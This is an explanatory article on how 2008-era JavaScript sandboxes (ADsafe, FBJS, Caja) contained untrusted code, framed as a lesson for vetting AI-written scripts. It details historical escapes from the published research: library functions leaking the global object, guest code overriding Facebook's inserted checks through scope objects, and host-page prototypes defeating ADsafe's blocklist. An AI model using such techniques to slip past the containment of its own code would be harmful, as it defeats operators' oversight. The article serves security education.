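# What failed JavaScript sandboxes imply for vetting AI-written code

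## What does it mean to contain a program by restricting its language?

A sandbox lets a web page or application run a program it doesn't trust while keeping its own data and controls out of that program's reach. The untrusted program is called the guest, and the page or application that runs it is called the host. Web sites needed sandboxes in 2008 because they displayed advertisements and small applications that strangers had written in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Operators of AI systems need them in 2026 to run model-written scripts, and some inspect those scripts in much the same way as web sites inspected strangers' code.

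Advertising is one way a host comes to run code from an author it has never met. A publisher rents part of a page to an advertising network, which may sublet the space to another network, and so on until an advertiser buys it. Some advertisers serve their material directly. *Preventing Capability Leaks in Secure JavaScript Subsets* (Finifter, Weinberger and Barth, 2010) describes an attack on the New York Times site on September 13, 2009. An advertiser posing as the telephone company Vonage bought an advertisement, then changed it so that it took over the whole browser window and pushed readers to download fake anti-virus software. It affected a number of visitors before the newspaper removed it. Inspecting the advertisement when it was sold would not have caught the harmful version, which came later.

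A host can contain such a guest behind a boundary that a lower layer enforces. The boundary may be a frame (a web page that the browser nests inside another but keeps separate), an operating-system process with its own memory, or a virtual machine that imitates a whole computer. The guest's author can then write any code, because the boundary does not depend on the program's text. Alternatively, the host can run the guest in the same language engine as its own code and accept programs only if it can tell from their text that they cannot do harm. The part of the language these programs use is called a safe subset.

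Both ideas are older than the web. *Isolating JavaScript with Filters, Rewriting, and Wrappers* (Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, 2009) points out that operating systems isolate processes from each other, while some software runs many lightweight threads in one address space and relies on the language to keep them apart. The paper expects web applications to need both kinds of isolation. *Caja* (Miller, Samuel and colleagues, 2008), the specification of one safe subset of JavaScript, compares the full language to a processor's full instruction set and the subset to "user mode", in which a program can compute anything but can access devices only through the operating system. It acknowledges that the analogy is loose. A processor refuses a privileged instruction when a program attempts it, whereas a host that relies on the guest's source code has to recognize the attempt beforehand from that code.

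### Why web companies did not simply use frames

Browsers already had frames, which would have prevented much of the harm from untrusted code, but advertisements and applications had to interact with the page around them. According to *Language-Based Isolation of Untrusted JavaScript* (Maffeis and Taly, 2009), sites often left advertisements unframed because a frame confines an advertisement to one section of the page, and formats that float over the rest of the page earned more. Most Facebook applications formed part of a user's profile and affected how it looked, so Facebook also embedded them directly in the page.

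Frames also gave the host little choice about what to permit. Finifter and colleagues cite Flash Player, a browser plug-in whose older versions had known security holes. The frame controls of the time could allow either all plug-ins or none. A language-based sandbox could let an advertisement run Flash only if the installed version was fully patched.

Strict isolation also hindered communication between frames that were meant to cooperate, as Barth, Jackson and Mitchell found in *Securing Frame Communication in Browsers* (2008). They found that frames were a weaker barrier than one might suppose, because most browsers let content in one frame navigate other frames to new addresses.

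Many sites avoided the problem by stripping every script out of the material they received. That was safe, but it left applications without their interactive features, and Miller and colleagues complained that such filters "disinfect the patient but leave a corpse". Finifter and colleagues accept that frame-based designs serve a number of purposes, including advertising. But web companies wanted close interaction and fine control, so they turned to language restriction, even though it posed a harder security problem.

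### The JavaScript involved

How hard the problem is depends on a few features of JavaScript. Most of them are conveniences that programmers use every day.

An object in JavaScript is a collection of named properties. The line `var ad = { title: "Shoes", width: 300 };` makes an object with two properties, and `ad.width`, which programmers call dot access, gives 300. They can also put the name in square brackets, as in `ad["width"]`. The brackets may hold any expression that evaluates to a name, according to *Property accessors*, a page on MDN, the standard reference site for web developers. After `var key = "wid" + "th";` the expression `ad[key]` also gives 300.

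Dot access, `o.name`, therefore shows a person or tool reading the program which property it will touch, while computed access, `o[expression]`, shows only how the program will work out the property's name when it runs. This is why Maffeis and Taly call it intractable to determine in general which properties a piece of JavaScript may access.

Objects also inherit properties from other objects. If an object lacks a property, the engine looks for it on that object's prototype, then on the prototype's own prototype, until it finds the property or the chain ends. After `var boot = Object.create(ad);` the new object `boot` has no properties of its own, yet `boot.width` gives 300 because `ad` is its prototype. MDN's *Inheritance and the prototype chain* shows that changing a prototype changes the properties available on every object that inherits from it, including objects created before the change.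 All strings on a page share one prototype and all arrays share another, and in the JavaScript of that period the chains on a page ended in a single common object. A host and a guest that run side by side also share these prototypes, unless something prevents it.

Functions are also objects, ones that a program can call. Given `function twice(n) { return n * 2; }`, a program can store `twice` in a variable, pass it to another function, or attach a property to it with `twice.note = "doubles a number";`. Like other objects, functions have built-in properties. Some of these support reflection, which lets a program inspect or reach its own objects, functions and constructors (functions that make objects). An object ordinarily inherits a property that leads back to its constructor, so giving a guest one object may also give it a path to others.

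Inside a function, the keyword `this` refers to the object the function is working on. Given `var lamp = { watts: 40, power: function () { return this.watts; } };`, the call `lamp.power()` returns 40 because `this` is `lamp` during that call. The value depends on how the function is called, not where it was written. When a program calls an ordinary function without attaching it to an object, `this` is typically the global object, according to MDN's *this*. Strict mode, an option in later editions of the language, leaves `this` undefined in that case, but the sandbox designers of 2008 had to work with the older rule.

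The global object holds all global names as its properties. In a web page it is `window`, as MDN's *Global object* notes, so a top-level line such as `var city = "Oslo";` also sets `window.city` to "Oslo". Through `window`, a script can reach the network, stored data and the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of objects that scripts use to read and change what the page displays. *ADsafety* (Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues, 2011) stresses that all scripts on a page share one global environment, where third-party scripts have the same privileges as the site's own. A guest that gets hold of `window` controls the page. This is the clearest case of an escape, in which a guest gains access the sandbox was meant to deny.

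The function `eval` takes a string and runs it as code, so `eval("2 + 2")` returns 4. That code runs with the caller's privileges, according to MDN's *eval()*. A tool that inspects the program before it starts finds only a call to `eval` and an expression that will produce a string, and that string may not exist yet.

The last feature is implicit conversion. When an operation receives a value of the wrong type, JavaScript usually converts the value, so `"Room " + 7` gives "Room 7". MDN's *JavaScript data types and data structures* explains that the engine converts an object by calling methods of that object, chiefly `toString` and `valueOf`, which the programmer can define. After `var room = { toString: function () { return "seven"; } };`, the expression `"Room " + room` gives "Room seven". That expression runs a function written by whoever wrote `room`, even though it contains no visible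 function call.

A safe subset seemed possible partly because there are fewer indirect routes than there appear to be. Maffeis and colleagues worked from a formal description of the third edition of the language standard, then in force, and found only three kinds of expression that explicitly access a property: a bare name, `o.name` and `o[expression]`. Only two built-in functions turn strings into programs. Even the properties that the engine accesses implicitly, as in implicit conversion, come from a fixed set, made up of the numbers that index arrays and eleven names. A designer could hope to deal with lists of that size one entry at a time, although browsers added features that were not in the standard.

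### Static checks, rewriting and wrappers

The simplest way to deal with a dangerous construct is to refuse any program that contains it. A static check does this by inspecting the program's text, or the syntax tree parsed from it, before the program runs. The check doesn't change the code, so an accepted program runs at full speed and behaves as its author intended.

Suppose a host wants to keep guest programs from accessing a property called `secret`. A checker can easily reject `o.secret`, but with `o[key]` it usually cannot determine what `key` will be. A sound check, one that never accepts a program that breaks the rule, has to reject `o[key]` unless it can rule out the forbidden name. It will therefore also reject many harmless programs that use the same syntax to step through an array. The designer can either accept rejecting those programs or postpone the decision until the program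 runs.

Rewriting postpones the check on property names until the program runs. The host changes the guest's source beforehand, so that `o[key]` becomes something like `o[check(key)]`, where `check` is a host function that examines the name. Honest programs can still use computed property names, but they run more slowly and may behave differently from the original when a check fails. Finifter and colleagues timed three translators that insert such checks and found that reading a property took between 21% and 1,493% longer, depending on the translator. They also saw a practical drawback for advertising, where every network in a chain of resellers can repeat a static check but can't easily verify that somebody else has rewritten a program correctly.

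Wrappers restrict what the guest can reach. A wrapper is a trusted object or function that sits between the guest and something powerful. For example, instead of a real page element, a guest might receive an object whose methods can change only the guest's own part of the page. Wrappers can also filter calls to a function. Politz and colleagues describe the browser function that creates new page elements as usually safe, but a guest could use it to create a script element and so load arbitrary code. A wrapper can block that request and pass on the harmless ones. The guest's source stays unchanged, and the host's own code can bypass the wrapper to avoid the delay it adds.

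The best-known systems, ADsafe, FBJS and Caja, combined these techniques in different proportions, and the combined techniques depend on one another. Maffeis and colleagues note that their rewriting and wrappers are safe only because the static check has already removed certain constructs. For example, code created at run time by `eval` has never passed through the rewriter, so it contains none of the inserted checks.

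Each of these techniques needs a rule for what to forbid. The rule can be a blocklist, which permits everything except what it names, or an allowlist, which permits only what it names. The two differ most in what happens when the designer forgets something. Leaving a harmless property off an allowlist breaks some legitimate program, and its author complains, but leaving a dangerous property off a blocklist has no visible effect until a guest program uses it. A blocklist can also become incomplete after it is written, because browsers gain features and, as Finifter and colleagues observe, the host page may add properties that the designer never saw.

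The most thorough form of allowlisting applies to objects rather than names. In an object-capability language, as Miller and colleagues define it, code can affect the world outside itself only through the references it holds, and it starts with no powerful ones. The host controls what guest code can do by choosing which objects to give it. Unmodified JavaScript did not work this way, because every script started with access to the global object. A safe subset had to remove that access before the host could limit a guest by choosing its references.

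### The attacker

In the threat model of Maffeis and colleagues, the attacker writes the guest code, which runs in the same JavaScript environment as the host. The page may have two guests, one honest and one malicious, or the same attacker may control both. The attacker succeeds by reading or changing sensitive properties of the host or of an honest guest. The defender's one advantage is that the site has the guest's code before the browser loads it and can inspect or rewrite it. Unlike C, JavaScript gives programs no direct access to memory locations, so memory is less of a concern. Miller and colleagues consider only hazards that come from the design, not bugs in the browser itself.

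Politz and colleagues take their criterion for containment from James Anderson's early work on reference monitors, the mechanisms that stand between a program and the resources it tries to use. Such a mechanism must resist tampering, operate on every access and leave no way around it. A claim that a sandbox meets this standard must hold for every guest program that could pass its syntax check, including programs nobody has written yet. Testing the sandbox on a thousand ordinary advertisements gives little evidence for that claim, because the people who write them aren't looking for a gap. An attacker who knows the rules can take time to search for one, and needs only one program that obeys every rule and still reaches something the host meant to withhold.

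## How did ADsafe, FBJS and Caja work?

In August 2008, designers presented five safe subsets of JavaScript in Sunnyvale, California, to a special group of the committee that maintains the language's standard. Ecma International's *2008 ECMAScript Archives* lists Douglas Crockford as the presenter of ADsafe, Marcel Laverdet of FBJS and Mark Miller of Caja. Crockford worked at Yahoo, Laverdet wrote for Facebook's developers, and Caja was a Google project. *Secure ECMAScript*, Crockford's (2008) introduction to the meeting, named static validation and rewriting as the two ways to constrain the language. ADsafe validated guest code, while FBJS and Caja rewrote it. All three also relied on a trusted library on the page, and guest code could affect the display only through that library.

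### ADsafe

An ADsafe guest, or widget, is a block of HTML with JavaScript inside it. The identifier of every element in the block must begin with the block's own identifier. Before the widget goes onto a page, the publisher or advertising network runs it through JSLint, a code-quality checker with an option that enforces ADsafe's rules.

JSLint rejects any widget that defines a global variable or uses one other than `ADSAFE`, the object that provides the library's functions. It also rejects `this`, which can refer to the global object, and `eval`. Certain names are blocked too. *JSON, ADsafe, and Misty* (Crockford, 2008) lists eleven forbidden words, including `constructor`, `prototype`, `caller` and `valueOf`, and also bans every word that starts with an underscore.

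The underscore rule protects `__proto__`, the name under which some browsers expose an object's prototype, and `__nodes__`, the property where the ADsafe library keeps its direct references to page elements. JavaScript objects had no private properties at the time. Politz and colleagues explain that the library hides `__nodes__` by relying on the checker to stop guests from naming it.

ADsafe allows square brackets only where the source code shows that they are safe. A widget may write `a[+i]`, because the plus sign guarantees a number, but not `a[i]`, because `i` might hold a forbidden name. For other computed names, it must call `ADSAFE.get` or `ADSAFE.set`, which Crockford conceded "can be annoying".

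An accepted widget goes onto the page unchanged. The page has already loaded the ADsafe library, which is about 1,800 lines of JavaScript. The widget calls `ADSAFE.go` with its identifier and a function, and the library runs that function with two objects, `dom` and `lib`. The widget can reach the display only through `dom`, while `lib` gives it access to any approved add-on libraries.

A query through `dom` searches only the widget's own block and returns the matching elements in a wrapper called a Bunch. The widget can call the Bunch's methods to change the text or style of those elements, but it should never hold the elements themselves, because every element has properties that lead back to the document and from there to `window`. The library also wraps the widget's event handlers, because when a visitor clicks on something, for example, the browser passes the click handler an object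 that contains direct references to page elements.

ADsafe also withheld the current date and the random number generator, though not for security. Crockford wanted people who reviewed an advertisement to be confident that it would not behave differently later.

### FBJS

Facebook fetched each application from its publisher's server and embedded it in a profile page. Developers wrote the markup in FBML, a variant of HTML, and the scripts in FBJS, which had the same syntax as JavaScript. Before embedding an application, Facebook checked that the code was valid FBJS and rewrote it, as Maffeis and Taly describe. The check excluded constructs such as `with`, which lets a program use an object's properties as if they were variables.

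The rewriter added a different prefix to all of each application's top-level names. In an application with the prefix `a12345`, the expression `document.domain` became `a12345_document.domain`. The application could no longer name the browser's `document` object. Instead, the new name referred to a wrapper, supplied by Facebook, that mediated between the application and the real document. The prefix also kept applications on the same page from overwriting each other's variables.

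The rewriter could not add a prefix to `this`, because `this` is a keyword, so it replaced it with `$FBJS.ref(this)`. At run time, `ref` checked the object that `this` referred to and returned `null` if it was `window`. Facebook developers could therefore keep writing ordinary methods that used `this`, which ADsafe authors could not.

FBJS handled dangerous property names with a blocklist. When the source code named one directly, as in `o.constructor`, the rewriter replaced it with a useless placeholder property. When the code computed the name, the rewriter wrapped the expression in a call to `$FBJS.idx`, which applied the same blocklist to the result. Facebook also redefined some built-in properties, such as `valueOf`, that could have returned `window` indirectly.

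Rewriting sometimes changed what harmless programs did. *Run-Time Enforcement of Secure JavaScript Subsets*, by Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, gives the example of a bare call to `toString()`. The call works in ordinary JavaScript because the global object inherits a function of that name, but FBJS rewrote it as `a12345_toString()`, which didn't exist. Developers also had to learn Facebook's own functions for changing the display. They wrote `this.setStyle('display', 'block')` until 2009, when Laverdet's *Try Out the New FBJS* announced a rewritten version that accepted the standard `this.style.display = 'block'`.

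### Caja

Caja, Spanish for "box", changed the guest's code far more. *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja* (2008) describes how a third party uploaded an application containing JavaScript, HTML and style rules, which a server translated before sending it to visitors' browsers. The specification by Miller and colleagues calls this translation "cajoling".

Caja first runs a static verifier, which rejects `with`, `eval` and all names that end in two underscores, some of which Caja reserves for its own records. The verifier also restricts `this`. A function that never mentions `this` can appear anywhere in the program, but one that does must be either a constructor or a method, and the guest may call it only in that role. If the guest copies a method out of an object, the method stays attached to that object and throws an error if called on another. Otherwise a guest could run its own function as a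 method of somebody else's object and read that object's private properties.

The translator then inserts a check wherever the program accesses a property. Reading `foo.p` becomes `___.readPub(foo, "p")`, or shorter code with the same effect, and other functions handle writing, deleting, calling and listing properties. The checks rely partly on records that Caja keeps on the objects themselves. According to Politz and colleagues, a hidden flag on an object shows whether guest code may write to a given property. Finifter and colleagues note that such run-time checks typically let a designer use an allowlist of property names, whereas ADsafe and FBJS used blocklists.

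The translator also turns each name that the program uses but doesn't define into a property of the imports object, which the host supplies. The translator's output is a single JavaScript function, called a module. The host page loads the Caja library, then calls the module and passes it the imports object.

This last step applies the object-capability idea that code can affect only what it has references to. Miller and colleagues imagine a page with one module that displays the local weather and another that has access to the visitor's bank account. The weather module cannot communicate with the bank module because its imports give it no way to reach it. To let the two cooperate, the host can put the same changeable object in both sets of imports.

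Modules on the same page still share built-in prototypes, and a guest that could alter one could use it to pass messages. Caja therefore freezes these prototypes, so guest code that tries to set, add or delete one of their properties throws an error. Caja also freezes the guest's own functions and prototypes once the program has finished setting them up.

Caja had more than one dialect. Cajita, or "little box", left out `this` and was meant for new programs. It was simple enough that its translator could run in the browser, which allowed a safe replacement for `eval`. Valija accepted more existing JavaScript but ran more slowly.

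### Dojo Secure, Jacaranda and Web Sandbox

Dojo Secure was a checker with a library. Zyp writes in *dojox.secure* that it aims to ensure a script can access or modify only the objects it has specifically received. Jacaranda, by David-Sarah Hopwood, was also a checker. Waldemar Horwat described it as "pure object capability" in notes on a November 2008 meeting, which Langel (2008) quotes in full in *Kona notes*. Microsoft's Web Sandbox was a translator like Caja but, by Horwat's account, it gave guests real references to objects and used the current context to limit what they could access on those objects.

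### One expression in five systems

Suppose a guest keeps prices in an object called `obj` and looks one up with `obj[name]`, where `name` depends on what the visitor selects. If `name` holds "shoes", the lookup is harmless. If it holds "constructor", the lookup returns the function that makes objects, which is outside the guest's own data. The source code is the same in both cases. Politz and colleagues compared what five systems run in place of `obj[name]`.

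| System | Code that replaces `obj[name]` | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| ADsafe | `ADSAFE.get(obj, name)` | The guest's author |
| Dojo Secure | `get(obj, name)` | The guest's author |
| FBJS | `a12345_obj[$FBJS.idx(name)]` | Facebook's rewriter |
| Caja | `$v.r($v.ro('obj'), $v.ro('name'))` | Caja's translator |
| Web Sandbox | `c(d.obj, d.name)` | Microsoft's translator |

In ADsafe, JSLint rejects the original expression, so the guest's author has to write the call to `ADSAFE.get` by hand. At run time, `ADSAFE.get` checks the name against the blocklist and returns the price of the shoes, but does not return the constructor. FBJS accepts the original expression and rewrites it. Its function `idx` returns "shoes" unchanged but replaces "constructor" with the name of the placeholder, so the guest reads a useless property. In the 2008 Caja specification, the call is `___.readPub(obj,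 name)` rather than the form in the table, but both forms pass the object and the name to a library function. That function can therefore return different results for different objects, which FBJS's `idx` can't do because it receives only the name.

A guest can't get past such a check by disguising the name in the source. Even if a program assembles "constructor" from fragments or decodes it from a list of numbers, `idx` examines the resulting string, as Maffeis and Taly point out.

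Maffeis and colleagues defined a subset that avoids the run-time check by banning computed names. But they considered the loss of bracket access one of its few serious restrictions, and they then defined a more permissive subset with a run-time check. The five systems in the table also used run-time checks, because web programs constantly look up properties by computed name.

So even ADsafe, which Crockford advertised as "static validation only", did part of its work at run time. The phrase was true of the guest's code, which was not rewritten, but ADsafe's library also ran checks during execution. Politz and colleagues counted roughly 50 run-time assertions in the library, 40 type tests and 60 calls to browser functions that act on the page. A flaw in any of these could make guest code unsafe even if it had passed the static checker, because the checker relied on the library to catch the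 rest.

### What the checks cost

Finifter and colleagues measured how much inserted checks slowed code down, using two small programs. One program repeatedly read a property, and the other repeatedly wrote to a property. They ran each program in Firefox 3.5, first as ordinary JavaScript and then after translation by Cajita, Valija and Web Sandbox, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Translator | Slowdown when reading | Slowdown when writing |
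|---|---|---|
| Cajita | 21% | 20% |
| Valija | 1,493% | 1,000% |
| Web Sandbox | 1,217% | 634% |

A slowdown of 1,493% means that the translated program took about sixteen times as long. All three translators check every access, but they differ in how they run the checks, and that explains the gap. Cajita copies the checking code into the guest's program wherever a check is needed, which makes the program longer but avoids a function call. Valija and Web Sandbox call a function for each access, and those calls prevented the browser from fully optimizing the program during compilation.

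The tests only accessed properties, so they show something close to the worst case. A program that spends most of its time waiting for the network or drawing on the screen would slow down much less. The researchers did not time FBJS or ADsafe, though ADsafe's guest code runs at normal speed except when it calls the library. The results still show how much compatibility could slow programs down, since Cajita was fast partly because it accepted a smaller language, which required developers to write differently. Visitors also had to download the libraries. Web Sandbox's was about 300K of source, or 28K compressed, according to *full tc39 and ses meeting notes* (2009), and almost all of it was policy rules and imitations of browser functions.

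Advertising networks had another reason to prefer checkers, because every network in a chain of resellers can repeat a static check. Finifter and colleagues call verifying somebody else's translation "quite challenging", since the network would have to confirm that every inserted check is present and intact. Crockford made the repeatable test one of ADsafe's selling points. A network could even run it after delivering an advertisement, to find out whether the advertiser had followed the rules.

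Facebook didn't have this problem, because it fetched, rewrote and served each application itself. Yahoo was in a similar position with uploaded applications. ADsafe's designer worked at Yahoo, but *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja* reports that the company chose rewriting over static analysis.

### What the designers promised

Facebook's promise was the least specific. *Javascript on Facebook* (Laverdet, 2007) announced FBJS 1.0 as a way to make applications richer and more interactive "while protecting Facebook users' privacy". It didn't specify which objects or data a guest must never reach. When Maffeis and Taly set out to prove that FBJS worked, they had to choose a testable goal themselves, and they concentrated on keeping the application from reaching `window`.

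Crockford was more confident about ADsafe. Its documentation, which Maffeis and Taly quote, said that with a tool like JSLint "no human inspection is necessary to review guest code for safety". When he announced JSLint's ADsafe option, he offered to buy a plate of shrimp for anyone whose malicious program passed it without errors. But he warned the 2008 meeting that JavaScript and its many implementations might have undiscovered weaknesses, that browser changes were introducing new ones, and that "the wrappers must be flawless".

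Politz and colleagues later asked him what ADsafe was supposed to guarantee, and drew up a list from his answers. Provided that every widget passes JSLint and the page has not added anything to JavaScript's built-in prototypes, a widget cannot:

- load new code while it runs, or cause ADsafe to load code for it;
- affect the page outside its own block;
- obtain a direct reference to a page element;
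- communicate with another widget on the same page.

Crockford withdrew the last guarantee after the researchers found a counterexample. The condition about prototypes was a different kind of weakness, because it depends on the host page rather than the guest code. Politz and colleagues note that real pages often violate it.

Miller and colleagues promised that with Caja, web applications "can safely allow scripts in third party content", leaving aside bugs in the browser. Their June 2008 draft specification breaks this promise into narrower claims. Two modules are isolated from each other unless someone has given them references to the same mutable object. Guest code cannot alter a function, or any other object that Caja considers frozen, in a way that guest code could observe. Guest code also cannot reach JavaScript's built-in `Function` constructor, which turns strings into code.

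Caja's designers also called it a "fail-stop subset", promising developers that a translated program would either behave as it did before translation or fail, with an error or a missing value, rather than quietly do something else. The specification lists the exceptions they knew of, which they called "gotchas", and two departures from strict isolation. Caja let guests read the clock, which could help them leak information through timing. It also let them use the browser's random number generator, which on a poor implementation could reveal how often other code had called it.

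These claims were precise enough to test, but the code behind them was hard to check. The Caja project commissioned an external review in 2008, and Politz and colleagues quote the reviewers' complaint that "no map states invariants and points to where they are enforced". A reviewer could read a guarantee in the specification and still not know which lines of code were supposed to enforce it.

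## How did approved code reach objects it was meant never to touch?

In late 2008, Maffeis and Taly tried to prove that a Facebook application written in FBJS could not reach `window`, but they found four ways it could. They reported that such an application would pass Facebook's check, go through the rewriter, and then control the whole page when it ran. Their own demonstration only opened a dialog box, but an application with this access could read the page's cookie, alter the visitor's profile, interfere with other applications or suppress advertisements.

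Approved code could reach forbidden objects because the source text alone did not determine which objects the running program would get. That also depended on how the program called a function, where the language kept its variables, and what the host page had added to objects it shared with the guest. An attacker therefore did not have to disguise a forbidden word, even though the checker and the rewriter handled the source text as their designers intended.

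### Library functions that returned `this`

The value of `this` can change when a program copies a method out of its object. In the earlier example, `lamp.power()` returned 40. After `var p = lamp.power;`, the call `p()` runs the same function without the lamp, so `this` is the global object, `window`. The function then looks for `watts` on `window` and finds nothing. The call is harmless because the function returns only a property of `this`. A function that returned `this` itself would give the caller access to `window`.

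FBJS passed every `this` in the guest's code through the checking function `ref`. But guests could also call Facebook's own library, and Maffeis and Taly found two methods there that returned `this` unchecked. One set a handler for messages that the application sent, and the other encoded a string as HTML. If a guest called either method as a plain function instead of on its object, it received `window` without the value passing through `ref`. The attack worked in every browser that ran JavaScript.

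Facebook repaired both methods by adding a check that `this` was not `window`. But the sandbox requires that no library function a guest can call ever returns something dangerous. Somebody has to confirm this for each function, including any added later. JavaScript programmers also often return `this`, because it lets them call several methods in a row on one object.

Some of the language's built-in functions had the same defect. Under the third edition of the standard, the array methods `concat`, `sort` and `reverse`, as well as `valueOf`, could return the global object if a program called them in the wrong way. A host cannot edit functions that come with the browser. It could try deleting them before the guest runs, but Maffeis and Taly found that deletion worked differently across browsers. Safari removed a built-in object permanently, while Firefox restored the original `Array` and its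 methods after a program deleted it.

ADsafe banned `this` in guest code, but the same mistake appeared in its trusted library. *Typed-Based Verification of Web Sandboxes* (Politz, Guha and Krishnamurthi, 2014) recounts that Maffeis and his co-workers found an ADsafe wrapper that returned `this`, so a guest could obtain the global object by calling the wrapper as a plain function.

The mistake can also happen when the host calls a function that the guest wrote. Google Caja's *Global scope reachable via this from functions not invoked as methods* warns that if trusted code calls such a function on its own, not as a method of an object, `this` inside it is the global object. The same thing happens when a page passes a guest's function to the browser's timer function to run later. Caja's page describes the danger for guest functions that have not been rewritten to stop when `this` is the global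 object.

In Ecma International's *Compatibility Between ES3 and Proposed ES4* (2007), the language's designers wrote that falling back to the global object "is not useful behavior" and could lead programs to set global variables by accident. For the planned fourth edition of the standard, they proposed a different rule for functions nested inside other functions. That edition never appeared, and strict mode eventually became the remedy.

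### A guest that replaced the checks

The two library methods gave the guest code direct access to `window`. The other two FBJS flaws depended on how JavaScript looks up variables, and they let the guest code disable Facebook's run-time checks.

Each function call has its own set of variables, called a scope, and scopes nest. If the page contains `var rate = 5;` and a function contains `var rate = 9;`, code inside the function that reads `rate` gets 9, because the engine searches the innermost scope first and moves outward until it finds the name. The outermost scope is the global object, which a program can inspect and alter through `window`. A program can use the variables in an inner scope, but it normally can't access that scope as an object to inspect or alter.

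The third edition of the standard broke this separation in `catch` blocks, which handle a thrown error and give it a name, and in named function expressions, which can call themselves by name. In both cases, the standard required the engine to create an ordinary object, store the name on it as a property, and search that object before the surrounding scopes. If the stored value was a function and the program called it by that name, the engine treated the call like a method call and set `this` to the scope object that held the function.

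A guest could therefore obtain one of its own scopes. `ref` only tested whether `this` was `window`, so it let a scope object through like any harmless object. The guest could then add properties to the scope object, and each one became a variable for the code inside that scope.

Facebook's rewriter inserted calls to `ref` and `idx` throughout the guest's code, and the engine looked up those names like any others. A guest could put its own function called `ref` in the inner scope, where the engine would find it before Facebook's. Every inserted check was still present, but within that scope, calls to `ref` ran the guest's code. The mechanism therefore failed Anderson's requirement that it resist tampering.

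Whether an attack worked depended on the visitor's browser. Maffeis and Taly tested both routes and found that most browsers departed from the standard on at least one. Where a browser did so, it set `this` to `window`, which `ref` detected and replaced with `null`.

| Browser | `this` in the `catch` case | `this` in the named-function case |
|---|---|---|
| Safari | Scope object | Scope object |
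| Opera and Chrome | Scope object | `window` |
| Firefox | `window` | Scope object |
| Internet Explorer 7 | `window` | `window` |

Both attacks worked in Safari, which followed the standard in both cases, but neither worked in Internet Explorer 7, which didn't follow it in either case. Testing FBJS only in Internet Explorer would have missed both attacks, and reasoning only from the standard would have predicted attacks that failed in some browsers. Facebook's visitors used all of these browsers, so FBJS needed to be safe in each.

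Facebook repaired all four flaws within 24 hours of the researchers' report. For the scope attacks, it moved `ref` and `idx` into a private object called `$FBJS` and stopped guests from using that name as a property. This is why the inserted calls in later versions read `$FBJS.ref` and `$FBJS.idx`. If a guest tried to add its own `$FBJS` to a scope object, the rewriter would change the name to the useless placeholder.

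The repair protected the checks, but guest code could still reach scope objects, and this soon led to another break. In March 2009, Maffeis and colleagues examined the function `idx`, which compared computed property names with the blocklist. It had to reject objects passed in place of names, because an object can supply a different string each time the engine converts it. `idx` identified objects by testing whether they inherited from JavaScript's common prototype. In Safari, scope objects had no prototype, so `idx` treated them as non-objects. Guest code could use one to get a forbidden name past the blocklist and escape the sandbox.

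This time Facebook changed `ref`. The new version checked whether the visitor was using Safari and, if so, whether `this` was an object that could defeat the test in `idx`. Maffeis and colleagues considered this repair "not very robust" because Facebook had left `idx` unchanged, and some browser might offer another object without a prototype that a guest could reach without using `this`.

A more general fix would have recognized scope objects and withheld all of them. The researchers concluded that no JavaScript expression could recognize them in a browser that followed the standard. Code can detect a scope object only if the engine searches that scope when looking up the code's variables. The named-function route met this condition, so the researchers could write a working check for Firefox. In the `catch` case, the guest had defined its function before the new scope existed, so a check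 inside that function could not detect that scope.

Ecma International's language committee had documented the rule behind these attacks about a year before Facebook had to deal with it. In a November 2007 note, the committee called the behavior a bug and supposed that the standard's writers had reused an existing mechanism "without fully considering how that would make the private scope objects visible". The committee also mentioned a security hole, but meant a different problem, in which a program replaces the constructor that makes the scope object. It also recorded which browsers already departed from the rule. The note was public, so FBJS's designers could have found the hazard, but only if they had checked a compatibility note for a future edition for threats to their sandbox.

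Browser developers had their own reasons to abandon the rule. In a June 2008 discussion at WebKit, the project behind Safari's browser engine, developer Oliver Hunt noted that Internet Explorer and Firefox contradicted the standard on `catch` blocks. He proposed that WebKit do the same, both for compatibility and to let the engine optimize code in those blocks. The fifth edition of the standard then changed both rules. According to javascript.ru's *Annotated ECMAScript 5.1*, a function called from a `catch` block in this way now receives `undefined` as `this`, and the name of a function expression is no longer stored on an ordinary object.

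Even experts found the old behavior hard to test. Miller (2010) reported to WebKit in *Old catch-clause scoping bug still unfixed* that the flaw remained, then withdrew the report 80 minutes later. Miller had run the test at the top level of a program, where `this` was the global object. Changing a property on it also changed the global variable that the test printed, so a correct engine gave the same output as a faulty one. When Miller repeated the test inside a function, the engine behaved correctly.

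### Host pages that changed the prototypes

FBJS ran on pages that Facebook controlled. ADsafe's guests were advertisements that could run on any publisher's page, and its designer could not know what else that page contained. If a publisher added a method to the prototype that all strings share, the guest's strings had that method too. JavaScript programmers often did this to give strings and arrays convenient functions that the language lacked.

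ADsafe's blocklist covered the dangerous properties of a page with no added scripts. It could not include methods that publishers had not yet written, so guest code could call them. Maffeis and Taly noticed the problem while trying to prove that the 2007 version of ADsafe kept guest code away from global variables. They found that Prototype, a very common JavaScript library, gave strings a method that ran their contents as code. ADsafe banned `eval`, but on a page that used Prototype, guest code could do the same thing by calling that method, which was not on the blocklist.

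Yahoo responded by adding ADsafe's condition about the host page's prototypes to the documentation. Maffeis and Taly called this "only a partial solution", because it left the page's editor to meet a complicated requirement without guidance. They suggested that each host page supply one list of names that guests must not write to and another of names that guests must neither read nor write. The verifier would then reject any advertisement that mentioned any of these names. But Maffeis and Taly had no automatic way to produce the lists, so someone would have to know which of the page's functions were dangerous.

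The condition was also hard to reconcile with ADsafe's promise, quoted by Finifter and colleagues, that guest code would be safe "on any web page". ADsafe's page now says "on a web page" and still includes the condition. The condition would matter little if publishers rarely broke it. In May 2009, Finifter and colleagues measured how often they did.

### An experiment on 90 sites

The researchers started with the 100 most popular sites in the United States, as ranked by the web-traffic company Alexa. They removed nine adult sites and one blogging site for which they could not choose a representative page, leaving 90. If a site's home page was only an entrance, they chose a page more like those that carry advertisements. On Facebook, for example, they used the first page a visitor sees after logging in.

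They then modified WebKit to record JavaScript objects and the references between them as a graph. Whenever a program stored one object as a property of another, the browser added a link between the two. A guest can reach an object if a chain of permitted links leads to it from something the guest already has.

The test had two phases. Finifter and colleagues used a program between the browser and each site to insert a script ahead of the page's own code. The script acted as the most capable guest that ADsafe's rules would allow, and created one object of each of twelve built-in types. The browser marked these objects and everything reachable from them as vetted. ADsafe's designer had presumably examined all of them, since a guest could reach them even on an empty page. The browser followed only links that an ADsafe guest could use, plus links to prototypes, which a guest uses implicitly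 but isn't allowed to name.

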